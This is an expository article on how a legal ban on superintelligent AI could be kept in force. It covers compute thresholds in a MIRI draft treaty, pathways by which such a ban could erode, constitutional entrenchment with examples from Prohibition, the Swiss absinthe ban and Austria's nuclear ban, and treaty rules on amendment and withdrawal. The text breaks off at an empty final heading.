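# Mechanisms for keeping an AI ban in force over the long run

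## What an AI ban would forbid, and what would weaken it over time

An AI ban is a legal prohibition on developing artificial intelligence above some level of capability or generality, with no planned early end. Most proposals aim at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that one built anywhere would endanger everyone. Proposals differ on how long the ban should last. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent one (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt until researchers have good grounds for thinking work can safely resume, which might take decades. Either ban would have to outlast the governments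 that adopt it and withstand erosion, the gradual loss of force through technical change, weak enforcement, exemptions or withdrawal.

As of December 2026, no country has such a ban in force. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors presented it in September. The United States instead has a voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Abroad, Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks, and in November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,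 Bessent says*, 2026). (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" in these announcements to mean AI in general.) None of these arrangements limits how capable a system anyone may train.

### Why the proposals count operations

An AI model gets its abilities through training. Computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and adjust its parameters, which are billions of numbers, a little at a time until the output improves. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

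AI development runs on AI chips, specialised processors that do many multiplications at once. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is a common yardstick and performs about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips are the obvious thing for a ban to control because they are physical objects that very few firms can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML produces the most advanced lithography machines, which are needed to make them.

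Compute is only part of what makes a model good, however. Researchers also find better methods and data, which reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. This is called algorithmic progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on a standard test of general knowledge. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes this progress in terms of "effective compute", which is the number of operations a developer performs multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. A law can cap the number of operations fairly easily, but limiting the gains in efficiency is harder.

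### The reference design

The reference case throughout is a proposed treaty to be led by the United States and China. Four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a full draft in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They describe many of its numbers as best guesses. MIRI regards human extinction as the likely result of superintelligence built with present methods.

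The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP of further training, because many are public and no government can recall them. People may continue to use these models.

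The hardware rule supports the training rule. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (roughly $500,000 in 2025) must be kept at a declared site where inspectors can monitor it. A private cluster of 16 H100s would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but it would have to run without pause for two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that would help a developer evade the monitors.

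These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft allows. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts about 30 models above 10^25 as of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number to leave room for algorithmic progress. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the draft limits training compute instead.

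The design lets existing models stay in use because of a judgement, made in August 2025, that running them could not do much to advance superintelligence. This is probably the most outdated part of the design. AI companies are now racing to automate AI research, and a model that can do that research is dangerous to use as well as to train.

### Enforcement and entrenchment

Keeping a ban like this in force requires both enforcement and entrenchment. Enforcement makes people obey the current rule. Inspectors count chips and read training code, and governments punish violators. Entrenchment is any arrangement that makes a rule harder to repeal, break or neglect than an ordinary rule. In the MIRI draft, data centre inspections are enforcement, and the twelve months' notice a state must give before withdrawing is entrenchment. Some mechanisms do both. A lock built into every AI chip could stop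 a forbidden run today, and a later government that wanted to remove the lock might have to replace the hardware.

A legislature can end a ban by repealing it, however good the inspectors are. A ban can also fail because its rules are too hard to change, which is easier to overlook. Suppose every country wrote "no training above 10^24 FLOP" into a constitution that nobody could amend. As algorithms improved, developers would need less compute to reach the same capability, and after some years a legal run could produce the system that the drafters feared. Entrenching the number would then work against the ban's purpose, because countries could not lower it.

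For this reason the MIRI draft lets a technical body change the thresholds, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. The head of that body can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If they disagree, the old threshold returns. Deadlock protects most entrenched rules, but it would slowly undo this one because algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold less restrictive every year.

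### How the ban would wear away

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes fifteen ways governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He is also at MIRI and analyses essentially the same regime. He groups the pathways into failures in governing hardware, training thresholds that stop working, dangerous models that already exist, and politics, and grades each one as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

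The spread of chips could weaken a ban over time. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but a ban depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, and a small share of a growing stock could be enough for a secret training run. Smuggled chips leave few records. Governments that expect a ban may hoard chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count those in military sites. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100, so a limit of 16 chips would be demanding to enforce. Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, although he also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The problem may ease a little with time, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If inspectors kept control of new production, a hidden stock would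 age, though a patient violator might keep old chips running for longer.

Distributed training, which splits a single training run over many small clusters linked by network connections, could also weaken the same rule. If the technique becomes good enough, each cluster could stay below the 16-chip line while together they train a model using far more than 10^24 FLOP. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for doing this. Regulators could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run produces. Each measure is more intrusive than the last, and a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. Barnett's grade is again "difficult".

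Barnett is much more pessimistic about dangerous models once somebody has trained one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a cluster of a few. The leading open models are about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. A company that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy could not prove this to a rival government, because verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. Release is worse, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a ban on training no longer affects it, and governments would have to monitor how people use even small clusters. Barnett rates both the development and the release of such models as almost impossible to reverse, and he gives continued algorithmic progress the same rating.

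He counts lobbying by AI companies, states that refuse inspection, and leaders unwilling to punish violations as reversible political pathways. But it would be difficult to reverse a society's dependence on ever-better AI, or the spread of power over AI well beyond Washington and Beijing.

These grades are one researcher's judgement, with no measurement behind them, but they follow an understandable pattern. Whatever depends on a decision, people can decide again. Hardware and habits are slow to change. Knowledge and software, once copied, stay copied. (Distributed training is an exception, being knowledge that Barnett grades as merely difficult, perhaps because regulators still have moves left against it.)

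The pathways also contribute to one another, so the mild grades are more worrying than they look. In Barnett's map of the connections, a lack of enforcement can cause the restrictions on research to fail, which can cause further algorithmic progress. A government that resumes enforcement after a lax decade cannot undo the progress made in the meantime. Barnett finds no clear points of no return and recommends acting early for that reason, since people might not notice when the damage becomes irreversible.

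### How fast the thresholds lose their meaning

A rough calculation shows how much depends on algorithmic progress. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s at 990 trillion operations a second each, can perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, or about 5×10^23 in a year. Real training seldom keeps chips fully busy, but Scher and colleagues assume half utilisation in a coarser number format that runs about twice as fast, which gives about the same total.

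Suppose a dangerous model would need 10^26 FLOP today (this figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the true one). A year's work on the cluster would supply 1/200 of that. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of g every year, a year's work becomes sufficient after log(200) / log(g) years, which is about 5 years if g is 3 and about 56 if g is 1.1.

Published estimates of g vary widely, and Barnett gives the range as 3 to 60. The usual figure, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data. MIRI wants the ban, which may be a reason to discount its top figure, but Epoch AI also considers high rates plausible. Its best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. All the estimates are shaky because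 companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives the best reason to expect slower algorithmic progress for small violators. It reports that efficiency gains over the past decade total less than a hundredfold at low compute, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold overall. Its experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, however, and according to Epoch AI, the results extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP imply gains of about 2.2-fold a year. The unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could do more than 10^23 FLOP in a year, so it is not small in the paper's sense.

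| Yearly fall in the compute required | Basis | Years until 16 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Illustrative: research almost stopped | 56 |
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Historical rate, 2012–2023 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure | 1.3 |

The other numbers in the calculation matter little while research continues at its historical pace of threefold a year. Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 chips to 8, but at that pace halving it adds less than eight months. If the dangerous amount of compute turned out to be 10^27 instead of 10^26, the ban would gain about two years. With progress at 1.1-fold a year, the same two changes would add about 7 and 24 years, so tight chip rules help over decades only when research is slow. After eight or nine years of threefold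 progress, even an ordinary home computer, with perhaps a tenth to a third of an H100's power, could do the dangerous training run in a year. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible at about that point.

So how long the ban lasts depends mainly on how much it slows research. A ban on building stronger models might slow research somewhat even without rules on research itself, because part of the recent speed probably comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Under the ban, violators would have no stronger teachers. It is unclear how much this would help, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Stopping people from inventing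 new algorithms would also not be enough, because Epoch AI credits much of the gain to better data. The MIRI draft therefore includes data curation and data generation among the methods it controls.

Nobody has shown that any government could hold progress to 1.1-fold a year, and the smooth curve is a simplification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 7.2 on its own. If a ban had slowed research to 1.1-fold a year, one discovery of that size would use up about 21 of the 56 years.

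## Writing a ban into a constitution

A government that wants its AI ban to outlast it can give the ban a legal status that makes it hard for later governments to change. The bills now under discussion would not do this. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes two, the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States and one in Britain, and both would be ordinary statutes. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, but any later Congress could repeal it by the same procedure that passed it. On the orthodox view, the British Parliament cannot bind its successors, so a British ban could not be given a higher status.

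A legislature could try to protect a statute by making it harder to repeal. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, give the example of a ban on bicycles in the park that can be repealed only by two-thirds of both houses. A later majority could repeal the two-thirds rule first and then the ban, unless the rule also covered its own repeal. American courts reject such provisions because they hold that one legislature may not bind the next. In 1879 the Supreme Court refused to enforce an Ohio statute that had "permanently" made one town the county seat. Posner and Vermeule think the courts are wrong, since legislatures already constrain their successors with debts, contracts and new agencies, but theirs is a minority view.

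A later legislature could defeat a constitutional ban without repealing it. If the constitution banned bicycles in parks, for example, the legislature could declare that two-wheelers built after 1900 are not bicycles, or order the park police to ignore cyclists and look for litter. Courts can recognize some of these tricks, as they do with tax avoidance. An AI ban would contain many words that a legislature could redefine, such as "training".

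A constitutional amendment ranks above ordinary law, but how hard it is to undo depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, Congress normally proposes an amendment by two-thirds of both houses, and three-quarters of the states, currently 38, must ratify it. Austria requires two-thirds of the votes in the lower house of parliament. In Ohio, a simple majority of voters can amend the state constitution, so a later majority could undo the change the same way.

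A few constitutions contain rules that no amendment may touch. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, protects the federal structure and the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The clause does not list itself among the things it protects, so a legislature might try to repeal it first and then amend the rules it protects, but most German constitutional lawyers treat the clause as unamendable too. Under Article 146, however, the whole Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. An AI ban with this protection would be about as secure as law can make it, but correcting a mistake in it might require replacing the constitution.

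### Entrenchment without legal rank

Social Security, the American public pension, has no special legal protection, but politicians find it extremely hard to cut. The usual explanation is that the programme created a large group of people who depend on it and defend it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment through legal rules about voting, repeal and amendment. A government can functionally entrench a policy by strengthening the policy's allies, weakening its opponents, changing who belongs to the political community, or moving decisions to a body that opponents cannot easily influence.

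Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants its climate rules to survive the next election. It could create tradeable emission permits, which would give their owners a financial stake in the system. It could also give wide powers to a sympathetic agency, or push polluting industries out of the country and so out of its politics. The first two ideas transfer fairly well to an AI ban. An inspectorate would defend its budget, and firms selling monitoring equipment or permitted AI products would profit from the rules. The third would defeat the ban's purpose, because a company that moved abroad to build superintelligence would still endanger the country it had left.

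A social movement can also help keep a ban in force. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines the claim by legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn that some ordinary statutes become almost constitutional after a successful movement wins them and an administrative system develops to carry them out. The American civil rights laws are the standard example, but they took decades of organising to win, and supporters of an AI ban think they have much less time.

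A law can also last simply because most people continue to want it, which Levinson and Sachs do not count as entrenchment. Laws against murder, for example, are durable without needing protection from voters. A ban's age is therefore weak evidence of how well its legal status protects it. That protection is only evident when a majority turns against the ban and still cannot remove it.

Constitutional rank may not be enough to keep a ban in force. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why constitutional commitments hold at all, since the people they constrain are often the most powerful in the country. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, worried that written limits would be mere "parchment barriers" unless politicians had their own reasons to respect them.

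### How long constitutions last

The largest body of evidence on durability concerns whole constitutions. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected the start and end dates of national constitutions since 1789, along with their contents. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) uses these data to test what raises the risk that a constitution will end. Wars and other crises raise it. In their theory, the main internal threat is an ambitious executive.

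Most constitutions are short-lived. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) gives an average life of 16 years for the roughly 760 constitutions the project then covered. For Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the publisher's description gives a median lifespan of nine years, while a University of Illinois page on the book gives nineteen. Some of the gap may come from how one counts constitutions still in force, whose final age isn't known yet. On either figure, half of constitutions would end before a ban lasting a few decades did.

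A constitution's survival depends on its design as well as luck. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100. Norway's dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton concluded that it survived because it is easy to change, as The Local reported. A Norwegian amendment has to wait for a general election between its proposal and the vote, which gives people time to reconsider without making change very difficult. Ginsburg and Melton think that people tend to replace a constitution that is too rigid to adapt. If so, making a constitution as hard to amend as possible is a poor way to protect an AI ban written into it.

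A constitution's lifespan is only a rough guide to how long one of its clauses will last. A new constitution often copies much of the old one, and a clause can be removed while the rest stays in force. The record of constitutional prohibitions is more useful, although it is small.

### Four constitutional prohibitions

The United States banned alcohol in its constitution, its highest law. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and a year later it became illegal to make, sell or transport "intoxicating liquors". In the Volstead Act, Congress defined these as drinks with more than 0.5 percent alcohol, which included beer. Enforcement was poor. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, leaving the work to a small federal force, and Maryland never passed one. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking first fell to about 30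 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years.

Thirteen states were enough to block a repeal. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the Eighteenth Amendment, said there was as much chance of repealing it as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. It was repealed three years later. In February 1933 Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment and sent it to special state conventions, avoiding legislatures in which supporters of Prohibition were strong. That spring, while ratification was pending, Congress used the method that Posner and Vermeule describe, legalising beer of up to 3.2 percent alcohol by weight by declaring that it was not intoxicating. The states ratified the amendment less than ten months after Congress proposed it. Once opposition to the ban was broad enough, its constitutional status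 delayed repeal only briefly.

Switzerland's ban on absinthe, a strong spirit flavoured with wormwood, lasted much longer. Campaigners blamed the drink for madness and crime, above all after a labourer who had been drinking it murdered his family in 1905. In 1908 some 63 percent of voters approved a constitutional ban, which took effect in 1910. Distillers in the Val-de-Travers, the valley where absinthe originated, went on making it secretly. The ban left the constitution when a full revision took effect in 2000, but remained in ordinary food law until 2005. It probably stayed in the constitution for 89 years in large part because most people cared little about it, as wine, beer and other spirits were legal. Its constitutional rank may also have helped, because few politicians would call a national vote for the sake of one valley's drink. If so, constitutional rank protects a ban fairly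 well against a small group with a modest interest in ending it.

Article 119 of the same revised constitution forbids all forms of human cloning. The Swiss ban has hardly faced a test, because nobody has credibly produced a cloned child anywhere, including in the United States, which has no federal ban on reproductive cloning. The article also limited how many embryos doctors could develop outside the body. Patients and doctors wanted that limit loosened because it stood in the way of genetic testing for couples at risk of passing on serious diseases. In 2015 about 62 percent of voters agreed to loosen it, and the sentence on cloning stayed as it was.

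Austria's case looks the most encouraging for supporters of an AI ban. In 1978 voters rejected opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, by 50.5 percent to 49.5. Parliament then banned nuclear power by ordinary statute. Supporters of the plant tried to reopen the question in parliament in the 1980s and failed, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned opinion firmly against them. The ban gained constitutional rank only in 1999. The *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999) forbids nuclear weapons on Austrian soil, the building of nuclear fission power plants, and the start-up of any that already exist.

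The ban survived its hardest years as an ordinary statute, after a close vote. Functional entrenchment explains more of this than legal rank does. Because Zwentendorf never opened, Austria never had the nuclear workforce or profitable operator that would have been the ban's strongest opponents. It could also buy electricity from its neighbours, some of it nuclear.

Demand and timing seem to have mattered more than legal rank in all four cases, though four are too few to prove it. For AI, the two factors point in different directions. Superintelligence resembles Zwentendorf in that nobody yet earns money from running it, but the companies trying to build it are already large, and many people use their current products. A ban that left useful models alone might be tolerable, as the absinthe ban was, because people would have plenty of legal substitutes. But as algorithms improved, regulators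 would have to lower the limit on training compute. Each cut would take away something people had a use for, so the ban would become more like Prohibition the longer it worked.

### Putting AI into a constitution

As of December 2026 there seems to be no proposal to write a ban on AI development into any constitution, even in the United States and Switzerland, where people often propose amendments. The closest is in Ohio, where a volunteer group called Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Henry, in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*, reported that in June the group had more than 70,000 of the roughly 413,000 signatures it needed and was aiming for the 2027 ballot instead of 2026. The requirement has since risen, because it is [10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor](#)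 and turnout in November broke records, as Kasler (2026) points out in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

 A simple majority would then be enough to pass the amendment, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* (2026).

The measure would stop most modern data centres in Ohio, but it would work poorly as an AI ban. A site just under the 25-megawatt limit could run about 18,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. At the utilisation Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP, the level the MIRI draft prohibits, in about sixteen hours.

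Other proposals concern the legal status or regulation of AI. The American broadcaster Glenn Beck has drafted an amendment to the US Constitution that would deny AI systems legal personhood, according to TheBlaze's *18 months to dystopia*. A bill in Minnesota would ask voters to declare that AI has no right to free speech. Critics quoted in Bomboy's *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (2026) fear that the wording would also restrict people who write with AI's help. The Swiss Internet Initiative, published in March, would have the federal government regulate online platforms and generative AI systems but would not ban building such systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Chancellery published Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2026).

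A constitutional AI ban would have to define what it forbids in words that still worked decades later. A fixed compute threshold would become too lax as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall below 2×10^19 within ten years to stay equally strict. In the United States, each reduction would need ratification by 38 states, and Congress last proposed a successful amendment in 1971.

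A definition based on capability would not expire in this way, but people would disagree about what it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having these traits. Reason dislikes most such bans, but the objection has some basis in the wording, which is much broader than "better than humans at everything".

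Austria's nuclear ban was easier to define than an AI ban would be, because engineers can agree on whether a plant splits atoms. Even so, the backers of an Austrian petition, *Energieangebot erweitern* ("expand the energy supply"), want to limit the ban to the fission of uranium and its products and permit other nuclear technologies. The existing ban on power plants does not cover nuclear fusion.

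The drafters could instead put only the principle in the constitution and let the legislature set the details, as the Eighteenth Amendment did. A hostile legislature could then weaken the ban by statute, as Congress did when it legalized low-alcohol beer in 1933. Letting ordinary majorities tighten the limit but requiring two-thirds to loosen it would partly solve this, but it would still fail if the legislature did nothing. To guard against that, the text would need to lower the limit automatically unless a large majority voted to stop the cut, and the drafters would have to guess the right pace in advance.

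Somebody must also enforce the ban against the government itself, which might want a secret military programme. American courts can strike down statutes, but they usually refuse to hear citizens who complain only that the government is failing to enforce the law against others. Swiss courts must apply federal statutes even when these conflict with the constitution. Chinese courts cannot overturn legislation on constitutional grounds, and the Communist Party controls the legislature, which can amend the constitution. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2.

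A constitutional ban with the same wording in both countries could be very hard to remove in the United States and quite easy to remove in China. If only the United States adopted one, Chinese developers would be free to continue, and fear of falling behind them would give Americans a strong reason to repeal it.

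## Treaty rules on duration, amendment and withdrawal

A treaty could reduce the fear of falling behind, because it would bind American and Chinese developers at the same time. It would also give foreign partners a reason to object if a government tried to drop the ban. But countries can usually leave treaties, and leaving one is often easier than amending a constitution. How firmly a treaty binds its parties depends on the terms negotiators set for how long it runs, who can amend it, and how a party can leave.

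### What applies when the text is silent

If a treaty does not address one of these matters, general international law applies. Most of the rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law.

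Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. If an AI ban had 150 parties and no other way out, any one of them could stop the rest from ending it. A ban between only the United States and China would be much easier to undo, because the two could cancel it by agreement a year later even if they had called it permanent.

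Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no rule on termination or withdrawal may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A party that may withdraw must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators could therefore prevent withdrawal from an AI ban by omitting a withdrawal clause and recording that they did so on purpose.

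States have sometimes withdrawn from treaties that had no exit clause. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) gives the examples of Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization around 1950. The states came back within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat the gap as a pause in participation. A state that left an AI ban for a few years might have enough time to build what the ban prohibits.

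Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says one likely trigger for an AI agreement is that a state outside it gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

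That argument would probably fail in court. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that changed circumstances had freed it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary relied partly on new environmental knowledge, which the court did not consider completely unforeseen. Any serious AI treaty would include rules about outsiders and algorithmic progress, so a party could hardly claim that either was unforeseen. The party might never have to defend its claim, though, because neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

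Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on breach, gives broader grounds for ending or suspending a treaty. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty. In a larger treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret superintelligence project surely would. In 2019 the United States suspended and then left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Russia denied the accusation. A government that wanted to leave an AI ban could make a similar accusation, and other countries would have trouble checking it if the evidence were secret intelligence.

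### Duration and amendment in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft includes its own rules on duration, amendment and withdrawal. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Governments can still leave, but they have to do so publicly. With a fixed term, a reluctant government can wait for the agreement to expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

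Article XIV gives the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, the power to amend the treaty. Other parties may send recommendations through the head of the technical body, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. If the Council wants an amendment, it sends the text and its reasons to all parties. The amendment takes effect as soon as every Council member agrees, and the other parties do not vote on or ratify it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, but a treaty may provide otherwise.

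Scher and colleagues argue that the two governments' vetoes make the agreement resilient to short-term pressure, because either government can block a relaxation. As with the thresholds, either can also block a tightening. But if both came to want superintelligence, perhaps as a joint project, they could lift the ban for the whole world by themselves. The Council can admit new members, each with its own veto, which would make the ban harder to loosen or tighten.

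MIRI staff have published a second design, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft's writers warn that they are not well versed in international law. Their treaty has a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which can change compute thresholds by majority vote. To amend the main text, a third of the parties must first support considering the change. All parties must then accept it, unless the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days.

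The second design suits a long ban better because it lets parties change the threshold easily while keeping the prohibition hard to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has a lighter procedure for technical changes. Its parties used it in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals, a year after somebody used one to poison a former Russian spy in England. But under the second design the United States or China could lose a vote on the threshold, which would make either less willing to join.

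Both MIRI drafts call for a conference of all parties every three years to review how the agreement is working, but the conference has no power to make amendments. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, a fixed compute threshold would become 27 times laxer between conferences, so the technical body would have to do most of the adjusting. Some other proposals call for more frequent reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty that requires at least one meeting a year on the threshold, and a recommendation from other researchers to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

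### Leaving the MIRI agreement

Under Article XV, a party may withdraw on twelve months' notice to the technical body if it considers that "extraordinary events" connected with the agreement's subject endanger its supreme interests. The withdrawing party alone judges whether events meet this test, which is nearly the same as the one arms control treaties have used since the 1960s.

During the twelve months before it leaves, a withdrawing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run AI systems above the agreement's limits after withdrawal. It must move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment, to a place the Council has approved, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other countries may still use sabotage or force against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

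Scher and colleagues write that the duty to give up chips goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. It would be far harder on some countries than on others. A country with a few imported clusters would lose those, while the United States would have to give up much of the world's AI computing power, and China would lose its own data centres and chip factories. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips and factories.

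The notice period is long compared with the time such a government would need to build a prohibited system. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, which the draft allows if inspectors monitor it, could perform 10^26 FLOP, the illustrative dangerous amount used earlier, in about twelve days. Preparing the run would take longer, but the breakout time, meaning the time a violator needs to go from permitted activity to a prohibited system, could still be well under a year. So twelve months' notice protects the other parties only if the leaving state lets the inspectors stay.

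The law would give the remaining parties little help after a state withdraws. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal releases a state from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise, and the MIRI draft requires a withdrawing state to give up chips during the notice year. Drafters could add a sentence to make that duty survive withdrawal. A state also remains responsible for violations it committed before it left, as Helfer explains in *Exiting Custom*. But complaints about a threat to peace usually go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

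Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and they cite North Korea, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty forbids all but five countries to acquire nuclear weapons. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

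In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, arguing that only one day remained of the withdrawal notice it had suspended in 1993. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for pausing one and resuming it ten years later. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite UN sanctions. Sanctions that could not bring back a small, poor country would be unlikely to bring back the United States or China.

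Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft, including kill switches in each other's data centres, chip licences that several governments must renew, and key data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. Helfer cites a treaty that shows why physical control matters, the 1934 agreement on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which ends only if both governments agree or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has wanted the Americans out for more than sixty years, but American forces still occupy the land.

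Domestic law could also make withdrawal harder. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but the conventional view is that the president can withdraw without asking Congress. George W. Bush did so in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could pass the same rule for an AI treaty, although no court has decided whether such a law is constitutional.

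### Notice periods in practice

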